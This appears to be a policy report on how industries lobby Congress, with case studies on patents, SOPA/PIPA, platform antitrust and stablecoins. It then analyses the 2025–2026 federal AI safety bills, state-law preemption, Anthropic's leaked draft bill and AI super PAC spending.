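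Small inventors lost on the issue they cared about most when the law gave priority to the first inventor to file instead of the first to invent. Large companies favored the change because they file early and often, according to the ABA Journal's *First-to-File Patent Reform Bill Goes to House; Small Businesses Oppose Change*. A coalition that included Johnson & Johnson, Dow Chemical and General Electric paid two lobbying firms $1.4 million. Congress kept the new rule and gave the smallest applicants, or "micro entities", a discount on fees. On the day the Senate passed the bill, an amendment extended micro entity status to public universities over Senator Tom Coburn's objection.

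The limited evidence does not show the harm that small inventors feared. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of the America Invents Act* (Han, 2021) compared how often small and large businesses overcame an initial rejection before and after the law, and found that small businesses did relatively better afterward. The comparison offers little evidence about inventors who never applied or who lost a race to file.

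The industry remained split after the law passed. In December 2013 the House voted 325–91 for a further bill against companies that buy patents mainly to sue. Leahy shelved the Senate version the following May. Techdirt's *Harry Reid Bows Down To Trial Lawyers And Big Pharma*, a hostile account, relayed reports that Reid, the majority leader, had told Leahy to drop it after trial lawyers and pharmaceutical companies complained.

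### How internet users stopped the piracy bills

Leahy also sponsored the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), which he introduced in May 2011 to fight foreign websites that sold pirated films, music and goods. Smith introduced the broader Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House that October. Film studios, record companies and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the bills, and internet companies opposed them.

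The dispute was mainly about who would have to act against a pirate site. PIPA would have let the attorney general seek a court order against a foreign site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting*. The order would have required search engines, advertisers, payment companies and the operators of domain name servers (which direct users to websites) to cut the site off. Copyright owners could also have sued. Critics called this censorship and warned that it would damage the internet's technical workings. A rival bill, the OPEN Act, would have placed no duties on search engines or domain name servers and used a trade agency to cut off payments and advertising.

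SOPA and PIPA had bipartisan support and seemed likely to pass quietly. In mid-January 2012 both sponsors offered to drop or delay the domain name clause, but the protest was already under way. On January 18, at least 75,000 websites went dark, including the English-language Wikipedia. Fram (2012), in *Online companies win piracy fight*, reported that Google collected 7 million signatures and that protest leaders counted 3 million emails to Congress. Eighteen senators withdrew their support for PIPA, including seven co-sponsors, according to eWeek. Two days after the blackout, Reid postponed the Senate vote and Smith put off further work on SOPA, and neither bill returned.

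Which side had more money depends on what one counts.

| Measure | Supporters, or the entertainment industry | Opponents, or the internet industry |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to sitting senators over six years | $14.4 million | $2 million |
| All lobbying by groups active on PIPA | At least $64 million | At least $12.8 million |
| All lobbying by each industry in 2011 | $91.7 million | $93 million |
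| Largest single spender on the two bills | Comcast, over $5 million | Google, about $4 million |

Fram's contribution figures come from the research group MapLight. The second row comes from ThinkProgress' *CHART*, the third from *Protest exposes Silicon Valley Hollywood rivalry* (2012) and the last from CNNMoney's *SOPA and PIPA attract huge lobbying on both sides* (2012). CNNMoney warns that its figures are very rough, since companies often report several bills together. Companies also don't have to disclose which side they are on, and CNNMoney lists Visa as a supporter while ThinkProgress lists it as an opponent. Studies that compare spending with results have the same problem.

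The result fits Olson's theory poorly, because millions of people with small stakes beat a compact industry. But protesting took each user only a few clicks, and companies with large stakes helped to organize it. Mitchell (2012), in *The secret behind the SOPA defeat*, argued that accounts of a popular uprising underrated how hard technology companies had lobbied. Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013), in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, mapped 9,757 stories about the bills and gave more credit to small technology news sites, advocacy groups and individuals, whose work larger sites then amplified.

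Both accounts can be true, since lobbyists could give members reasons to object while users made it risky to ignore them. Benkler and colleagues also caution that the pattern may not repeat. The subject fascinated people who knew how to campaign online, and they only had to block a bill, which is easier than passing one. A campaign for a new AI safety law would lack that second advantage.

### Smaller companies against the largest platforms

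In 2021 smaller technology companies backed the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have barred the largest platforms from unfairly favoring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. It would have stopped Google from unfairly ranking its own reviews above Yelp's, for example, and Amazon from using sellers' private data to compete with them. The Senate bill covered only platforms with huge numbers of users and, in general, a value or annual sales above $550 billion. Its main targets were Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta.

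Backers of the bill included Yelp, the search company DuckDuckGo, the speaker maker Sonos and Y Combinator, which invests in very early-stage startups. The four platforms, the Chamber of Commerce and several large technology trade associations opposed it, arguing that it would weaken security and break popular services. By mid-2022, the ad-tracking firm AdImpact had counted about $36 million of advertising against the bill and roughly $200,000 in support.

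Opponents also looked for small-business allies. CNBC reported in 2022 that the Connected Commerce Council, a lobbying group that Amazon and Google supported, listed some small businesses as members without their knowledge. Large companies evidently believe that legislators listen more sympathetically to small businesses than to large ones.

The House Judiciary Committee approved its version of the bill 24–20 in June 2021, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the Senate version 16–6 in January 2022, with five Republicans in favor. The Justice Department endorsed the bill that March. But its supporters split over a clause that barred platforms from applying their terms of service in a discriminatory way. Some Republicans hoped the clause would limit the removal of conservative posts. Four Democratic senators, led by Brian Schatz, asked in June 2022 for wording that protected content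 moderation. Amy Klobuchar, the lead sponsor, could not easily satisfy them without losing Republicans.

Majority Leader Chuck Schumer never scheduled a vote on the bill. The advertising's effect is hard to judge because the bill also needed 60 votes and its supporters disagreed about what it did. The platforms only had to delay it. In December 2022 Congress attached two modest antitrust measures to the annual spending package, neither of which restricted how platforms treat their competitors. One raised filing fees for the largest mergers, and the other made it easier for state attorneys general to keep antitrust suits in their chosen courts.

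### Stablecoins, banks and Fairshake

A stablecoin issuer takes in dollars, invests them in safe assets such as Treasury bills and keeps the interest. Banks feared that customers would move deposits into stablecoins, especially if the coins paid interest. As Stigler's theory would predict, the young cryptocurrency industry asked for federal regulation, which would give it legal status and make its products easier to sell to cautious customers.

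The industry had also spent heavily on the 2024 elections through Fairshake, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate its spending with candidates. Most of Fairshake's money came from the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on congressional races, including about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Both lost. Fairshake also spent about $10 million each to help two Democrats, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, win Senate seats. Its ads seldom mentioned cryptocurrency.

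The Senate Banking Committee, under a Republican chair, approved the GENIUS Act 18–6 on March 13, 2025. On May 8 a cloture vote failed 48–49 because Democrats, including some who had supported the bill in committee, wanted stronger safeguards. After negotiators changed the text, cloture succeeded 66–32 on May 19. The Senate passed the bill 68–30 on June 17, with 18 Democratic votes. The House passed it 308–122 on July 17, and President Trump signed it the next day.

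Banks and cryptocurrency companies each got part of what they wanted.

| Issue | Who pressed for it | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for companies that are not banks | Cryptocurrency companies | They may issue stablecoins under a federal or state license |
| Ban on interest | Banks | Issuers may not pay interest, but the act does not expressly stop exchanges from paying rewards |
| Keeping out large commercial companies | Banks and many Democrats | Public companies outside finance need unanimous approval from three federal officials |
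| State supervision | State regulators and smaller issuers | Issuers with up to $10 billion in coins may choose a state regulator with rules similar to the federal ones |

The ban on stablecoin interest soon proved less valuable than banks had hoped, because customers could still earn something very like interest. In August 2025 bank trade associations asked Congress to extend the ban to exchanges and issuers' affiliates, citing a Treasury estimate that stablecoins could draw up to $6.6 trillion out of deposits. In January 2026 Coinbase withdrew its support for a broader cryptocurrency bill, partly because the draft limited stablecoin rewards, and the Senate Banking Committee postponed its markup. The ban still counts as a surviving provision.

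### How well the patterns hold

A divided industry seems to produce deadlock or a narrower text. The clause that most divided established companies became law in only one of these four fights, the one over stablecoins. Applying the rule of succession to one success in four gives such a clause a 33% chance of enactment, with a 90% range of about 8% to 66%. The count includes two bills that failed, so this is not the clause's chance of surviving if a law passes. Four famous cases can't support a precise figure, but they suggest that a federal testing duty would struggle to become law if the largest AI developers were split over it.

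Some splits end in a detailed law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which divided copyright owners and internet companies, gave online services a safe harbor from copyright claims but required most of them to remove infringing material when an owner notified them, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Trading a protection for a duty is easier than compromising on patent damages, where one company pays whatever another gains. A split can also leave an industry unable to block a bill. The 2018 sex-trafficking exception to Section 230, the law that protects websites from suits over users' posts, passed after the main internet trade association dropped its opposition.

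Small companies often receive an exemption or a discount. Small patent applicants got lower fees, small stablecoin issuers got a choice of regulator, and the JOBS Act of 2012 eased securities rules for young companies. The larger members of a coalition give up little by agreeing to these concessions. Concessions do not guarantee that a bill will pass, since the platform bill exempted almost every company and still failed. They also do not always address the complaint. Lower fees, for example, did not resolve inventors' objections to the first-to-file rule. In the piracy fight, startups wanted no bill at all, and none passed.

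It is harder to measure how much legitimacy startups add, but both sides act as if it matters. Supporters of the piracy bills sent songwriters with guitars to the Capitol and kept film stars away because they didn't want the campaign to look like Hollywood's. Committees favor bills with varied supporters, but no study cited here isolates the effect of adding startups to a list of large companies.

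Election money probably works best when voters care more about other issues. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 63% of adults had little or no confidence that cryptocurrency was reliable and safe. But few voters chose a senator on that basis, so a legislator could support the industry without losing many votes. The entertainment industry's sevenfold advantage in contributions didn't help it after millions of users complained about the piracy bills.

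Fairshake's record is weaker evidence of its influence than it looks. Brown's defeat alarmed other Democrats, but Donald Trump won Ohio by about 11 points, and Brown lost by less than four. Republicans won 53 Senate seats, so Brown would have lost the committee chair even if he had kept his own seat. Donors also tend to choose candidates who already lean their way. Even Gallego, one of Fairshake's largest beneficiaries, refused to advance the bill on May 8. He had voted for it in committee, and he supported it again only after negotiators changed the text.

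## The federal AI bills and the interests behind them

Congress had not passed an AI safety law by early December 2026, but the proposals before it had changed substantially in eighteen months. The earliest would have stopped states from regulating AI without setting any federal safety rule. One of the latest would set a federal minimum and let states go further. Throughout that period, the main technology trade associations wanted Congress to override state laws, so the change gives some idea of how much of what they want they can get from Congress.

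### From a ban on state laws to a federal floor

| Date | Measure and sponsors | What it would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Clause in the budget bill (House Republicans; Sen. Cruz, R) | Bar state AI laws for ten years | Senate struck it, 99–1 |
| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Sens. Hawley, R, and Blumenthal, D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI | Pending |
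| November–December 2025 | Clause for the annual defense bill (House Republican leaders) | Override state AI laws | Leaders dropped it |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 (President Trump) | Challenge state AI laws in court and withhold some broadband money | Signed |
| March 20, 2026 | White House recommendations | Ask Congress for a single light national standard | Advice, not a bill |
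| June 4, 2026 | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft (Reps. Obernolte, R, and Trahan, D) | Require audits and bar new state AI rules for three years | Became the FRONTIER Act |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Obernolte and Trahan) | Require safety plans and override some state laws for three years | Pending; Trahan has outlined a revision |
| By September 2026 | "Kill switch" bill (Reps. Lieu, D, and Moran, R) | Let the Department of Homeland Security order model shutdowns | Pending |
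| September 2026 | Talks among Sens. Thune, R, Cruz and Klobuchar, D | Unpublished | Stalled |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | Let a court block dangerous models and override some state laws | Leaked; no sponsor |
| November 19, 2026 | Trahan's outline | Turn the FRONTIER Act's override into a floor | Full text unpublished |

The pending bills die when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

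The House passed the ten-year bar in May 2025 inside the Republican budget bill, by 215–214. Because clauses in a budget bill have to affect federal money, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the bar to broadband grants. He then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had objected to the original. Blackburn soon backed out and moved to strike the clause. The Senate agreed 99–1 on July 1, 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin understates support for the bar, because Cruz and its other supporters voted to strike it once the compromise had collapsed. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against striking it.

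House Republican leaders tried again that November with the annual defense bill, this time with President Trump's public support. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders gave up in early December. Unusually, neither attempt paired the override with a detailed federal safety standard.

The White House then tried to weaken state laws without Congress. Trump's executive order of December 11 told a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and it cut states with "onerous" laws off from part of a federal broadband program. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the order worked mainly through the threat of lawsuits and lost broadband funding. Officials also pressured individual legislators. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes their effort to get Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill.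 Fiefia campaigned on the issue of AI companies' political money and won his race for the state Senate. In March the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered defenders of state regulation federal safety requirements in exchange for limits on state AI rules. Their June draft would have required large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year and barred new state AI rules for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish plans that address catastrophic risk. It would also override state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called for a committee markup in September and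 for new language on containing AI systems. His call followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

In September, people inside the industry publicly warned about the dangers of advanced AI, but there was no agreement on a response. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that neither party had settled on a plan and that no bill seemed to have enough support. The override had made the FRONTIER Act unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, although Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what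 the party was doing.

Two narrower bills avoided the fight over state laws by focusing on what the federal government could do. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said the testing bill he wrote with Richard Blumenthal would add more formal procedures to work the administration was already doing informally. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted powerful models to have a kill switch.

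The Senate's main effort was a bill by Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that built on one the Commerce Committee had approved in 2024. Cruz was also working on it. The talks had stalled by September 29, and Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. She opposed a light-touch approach, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. She published her own framework in October.

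Democrats won both chambers on November 3. Sixteen days later Trahan released a section-by-section outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's override into a floor. The timing suggests the election changed what she thought she could get, but safety advocates and fellow Democrats had already been pressuring her. Her bill had also become the base text for the House's debate, so it was the natural place to press for changes.

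The defense bill was the last obvious vehicle of 2026 for an AI safety law. In September, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) described an attempt to use the bill for a different purpose. An antitrust exemption would matter to developers that want to coordinate on safety, since agreements between competitors can be illegal. The December 8 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions. Whole divisions went to a State Department authorization, an intelligence authorization, a water projects act and a forestry act, but none went to AI. A short AI clause would be easiest to place in the last division, "Other Matters".

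### What each group asked for

Early research on AI companies' influence relied on people who had observed it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture regulation. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a means of capture, 13 named advocacy, and 10 named influence over academic research. Their main worry was that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Such interviews record what informed people believe, but can't show that a company changed a particular clause. Letters, drafts and election filings from 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of what companies wanted, though they don't show what Congress would have done without the companies' influence.

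A staff trip in May 2026 shows what agenda-setting can look like and how hard it is to measure. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that a dozen congressional aides spent three days in Austin with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The aides included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two leaders of the Democrats' AI task force. A nonprofit affiliated with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, sponsored the trip. Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page draft bill four days after the aides returned, too soon for the trip to have shaped most of the text. The trip is better evidence that the industry had access to the people who would amend the bill later. It only partly fits the subsidy theory of lobbying,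 since some of the aides worked for Democrats who were not obvious allies of the industry.

| Group | Position on overriding state laws | Position on federal duties for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| ITI | Wants an override | Welcomed a draft that included audits |
| CCIA | Wants one national standard | Warned against restrictive rules that are not calibrated for risk |
| TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce | Want an override | Prefer light rules |
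| OpenAI | Asked for relief from state laws in 2025 | Offered voluntary cooperation with the government |
| Google | Asked for national rules on frontier models in place of state ones | Prefers rules targeted at particular risks |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Wants a national rulebook | Would regulate harmful uses and leave model development alone |
| Anthropic | Would accept a narrow override in exchange for a very strong federal standard | Supports disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation |
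| AI safety groups | Mostly oppose an override without strong federal rules | Want qualified evaluators and a workable power to stop a model |
| AFL-CIO, the largest union federation | Opposed the ten-year bar | Wants protections for workers |
| State attorneys general | Forty signed a letter against the ten-year bar | Want to keep their own powers |

The trade associations agree on an override but differ in what they will accept in return. ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, praised the June draft as a step toward "preemptive federal AI legislation", even though it would have forced the largest developers to pay for audits. Shaw reports that ITI and its members had lobbied for voluntary safety standards, so the praise suggests that some of them would accept audits to get an override. It does not show that they wanted the audits, or that they would have stopped lobbying against them once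 the override was secured. Most of ITI's members don't train frontier models and would never have to undergo an audit.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that the override would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on an assumption about how much state laws slow adoption, as Broadband Breakfast points out.

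CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Those laws cover discrimination, privacy, deepfakes and automated hiring as well as safety, and the FRONTIER Act would not affect most of those subjects. A company that sells hiring software in thirty states would gain almost nothing from the bill. That may be one reason CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

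State legislatures have given CCIA reason to prefer Congress. It opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a hearing in March 2026, and in May it asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto the bill, arguing that it would fragment regulation. Lamont signed it anyway. The association had spent time and money on one state while dozens of others were considering their own bills.

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. Google also asked for national rules on frontier models in its submission that month. Meta focused its submission on protecting openly released models from restrictions and on the legal right to train on copyrighted material. Meta later set up its own political committees for state races, which suggests that it did not expect Congress to protect it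 from state laws soon.

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, and startup groups argue that the override would protect small companies because startups can't afford to follow dozens of different laws. The argument is strong when applied to hiring or privacy laws, which can reach companies of any size, but weak when applied to laws that cover only developers with vast computing budgets or hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both small companies and large developers, and startups' names are useful to larger developers for the reason the 2022 platform fight showed.

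Opponents of the override came from both parties. Besides the 40 attorneys general, 17 Republican governors objected to the ten-year bar in June 2025. State officials have an interest in keeping their powers, so their letters are not independent evidence that state AI laws are good. The letters matter politically because a Republican senator can cite a Republican governor when voting against a Republican president's request. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that even the June draft stripped states of the authority to respond to real harms. That complaint concerns consumers and workers more than catastrophic risk. The coalition against preemption has included people who want much stronger federal AI rules and people who mainly want Washington to leave their state alone. These groups may disagree about a bill that offers a strict federal standard.

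### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had long taken a different public position from its competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the ten-year bar in the *New York Times* in June 2025 and called for a federal transparency standard instead. In February 2026 the company announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate national safeguards. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic said it did not want to sit on the sidelines.

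On October 16, 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms and the reaction to it.

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | Critics' objection | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Override rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting; keep child-safety and civil-rights laws | The federal standard is too weak to justify an override | The wording was "not precise enough", and states should keep an important role |
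| Stopping a model | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | This could be harder than under existing law | Courts should act quickly, but need a meaningful standard to prevent abuse |
| Outside evaluators | Evaluators register with Commerce, and the developer may pay them | Without licensing, they will compete to offer the least demanding checks | States should be able to help set standards for evaluators |
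| Harm that justifies a block | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | The thresholds are too high | They come from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider them |

The critics included people who usually share Anthropic's concerns. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim found the two bills mostly similar on preemption, the main difference being that Anthropic's would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim also objected that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules, while Anthropic itself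 expected rapid progress in AI. The draft did have better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, containment failures and the risks of automating AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the company had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard, and that the draft turned ideas the company had published months earlier into legislative text. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that the company would revise the preemption language. He wanted to make clear that states could still regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

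Mowshowitz accepted that a draft for Congress would be a compromise, but thought a company should not open negotiations with terms this weak. He disagreed most sharply about how to stop a model. Cimino had compared the proposed court process to the handling of urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answered that those are ordinary dangers, but a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward.

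Anthropic's recent experience may also explain the court process. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (*Lawfare*, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until July 1. That gives Anthropic an obvious commercial reason to want a judge to check the department's power. It also has a respectable reason, since an administration could use unchecked power over models to punish a company for its politics. Hashim and Mowshowitz both concluded that the draft put the company's protection ahead of everyone else's, while Cimino described it as a balance between acting quickly and preventing abuse. The same clause would serve either motive, as with Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists.

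Survival coding would normally miss a request that a company makes this early. Without the leak, the weak rules for evaluators might later have counted as "kept". Publication drew objections within hours or days, and the company promised changes within four days. That fits Culpepper's argument that companies do best when few people are watching, but the promise doesn't show that the company made the changes. Anthropic was also unusually exposed because its allies expected more of it than of its rivals. A similar draft from a trade association might have attracted much less criticism.

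### Lobbying and election money

The AI developers' lobbying budgets have grown quickly from a low base. OpenAI reported about $1.8 million of federal lobbying in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025, while Anthropic's total rose from about $0.7 million to just over $3 million. Meta reported about $26 million in 2025, but that covers all its federal lobbying, including on privacy, antitrust and children's safety. None of these totals shows how much a company spent on preemption. In Kang's energy data, lobbying spending of a few million dollars barely changed a proposal's chances.

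Much more money went into elections. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a planned $100 million and the support of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. According to Fortune (2025), it would back friendly politicians of both parties in state and federal races and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Citation Needed notes that the network copied Fairshake's structure and shares a strategist with it, and that one of its affiliates is a nonprofit that need not disclose its donors. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed counted $75.1 million across its four political committees as of June. The announced total could include pledges and money for the nonprofit, so both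 figures may be right, but the lower one is closer to what the network could spend openly on candidates.

Public First, its rival, wants stronger safeguards. At the end of June, the nonprofit Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic's own gifts had reached $40 million by August, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026), and the company barred the nonprofit from spending them on elections. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) adds that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. A restricted gift can still help a group's election work indirectly if it pays for things that other donors' money would otherwise have covered.

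The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, by Sledge's count, and 42% of that went to one race. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who helped write the state's AI safety law, ran for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Other AI-focused committees also spent money on the race, and Fortune (2026) put total spending at about $27 million. Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

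Leading the Future's main target, Bores, lost even though Public First had outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation. Bores argued that the money had moved AI from a minor issue to the forefront of politics. A losing candidate has reason to say this, but the donations to Public First Action that month are some evidence for it. The nonprofit's organizers attributed them to a backlash against Leading the Future's spending.

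The networks' records in other primaries looked far better. A CNBC report that Rep. Lieu's office reprinted counted 25 winners among the 26 Leading the Future candidates whose primaries had taken place. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and Bores was the only one to lose. These rates are almost useless as measures of influence, because a committee that supports candidates who are already ahead will win nearly every time. Both networks had good reason to back such candidates, since legislators may remember the help even if they would have won without it.

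Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers Sledge interviewed thought the industry had learned how much voters disliked AI and data centers. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race that autumn was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day.

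In all, AI committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and Leading the Future had just over $20 million left. Public First overstated the results when it called them a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Republicans it backed lost too, and many of these candidates would have lost in a national swing to the Democrats whatever the committees did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

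Comparing the AI committees with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, is more useful than looking at either AI network's tally. Unlike Fairshake, the AI committees faced voters who had views on data centers and jobs, and candidates who could use the donations as a line of attack. If public attention limits what an industry can buy, we would expect roughly this pattern. A single election can't establish that, though, and the committees may still benefit from their spending on safe seats, since dozens of members of the new Congress will have had their help.

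### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Gold (2026) observed in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that, a month before the election, industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite a warm welcome at the White House. The change in control matters most for the first draft of a bill. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. In September she asked for strong federal standards, independent testing and real safeguards, so a bill that leaves safety to the companies is unlikely to get a markup. In the House, Trahan will be in the majority and can treat her November outline as the starting point.

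Democrats still need at least four Republican senators and Trump's signature. Trump wants the override that most Democrats resist, and he rejects the restrictions they would demand in return. In the 98-issue study, significant change was rare when the administration resisted it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, is more hopeful about a federal standard but does not expect the election to end the patchwork of state laws.

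Delay in passing a federal law favors the states. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and other states are considering their own. Each new state law makes a federal override more valuable to companies and may make them readier to accept audits or reporting duties in exchange. It also gives the states more to defend. Trahan's outline sets a federal floor that states can exceed, which brings companies little uniformity, so it may have removed industry's main reason to support the bill.

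Cimino's reply to Anthropic's critics also said that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that does not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. Most of them are probably Republicans. If a Democratic bill keeps the floor, its sponsors will have to find their four Republican votes among senators, such as Hawley, who care more about safety or states' rights than about uniform rules.

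## Preemption: when federal law overrides the states

Other industries asked Congress for a single set of national rules before AI companies did. Untereiner (2007), who made the business case for uniform rules to the Senate Judiciary Committee, cited a survey that counted about 439 significant preemption statutes enacted between 1789 and 1992, more than half of them after 1968. Many companies that ask for such laws previously fought any regulation, and their reasons for changing sides help predict what they will accept.

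### Why opponents of regulation come to ask for it

In a 1985 article about how environmental law became federal, E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian offered an explanation of why an industry would ask Congress to regulate it. An unregulated industry would like to stay that way, so at first it fights each state's proposals separately, and it can tolerate losing in one state. But if several states move toward conflicting and increasingly strict rules, the industry has to choose between one set of rules and many. It then asks Congress for a national law that is as mild as possible and overrides the state ones. *Timing and form of federal regulation* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2007) summarizes the evidence that carmakers and soft coal producers sought uniform federal standards when state laws threatened them, which partly explains the first significant federal laws on air pollution.

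California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case that no other state needed to copy. They called for national standards only after New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits. Congress gave the executive branch power to set emission standards in 1965 and overrode state standards in 1967. The carmakers wanted the override to cover California too. According to Stanford's *California's vehicle emissions fight continues a 50-year struggle*, a House committee removed a proposed waiver for the state, but the full House restored it by a wide margin after California's members of both parties fought for it. Carmakers therefore had to meet two standards, and a dozen other states later aligned theirs with California's.

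Suppose, hypothetically, that complying with each state's rules costs a company $1 million a year and complying with a national law would cost $4 million. While only one state has acted, the company saves $3 million a year by keeping Congress out. Once six states have written different rules, it saves $2 million a year by supporting a national law that overrides them. If the federal law set only a minimum standard, the company could pay $4 million for the federal rules and more for every state that went further, so it would have little reason to want the law. And if the six states copy one another, complying with all of them may cost little more than complying with one.

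Companies can also expect Congress to be gentler than a determined state legislature. A Brookings essay argued that corporations feared aggressive state regulators and tax collectors more than a gridlocked federal government. Advocates of regulation can also benefit when companies turn to Congress. Hills (2007), in *Against Preemption*, contends that state regulation improves lawmaking in Congress, because companies that want uniformity are good at starting a national debate. The AI bills fit that pattern, since those that paired an override of state law with safety duties appeared only after attempts at an override alone had failed.

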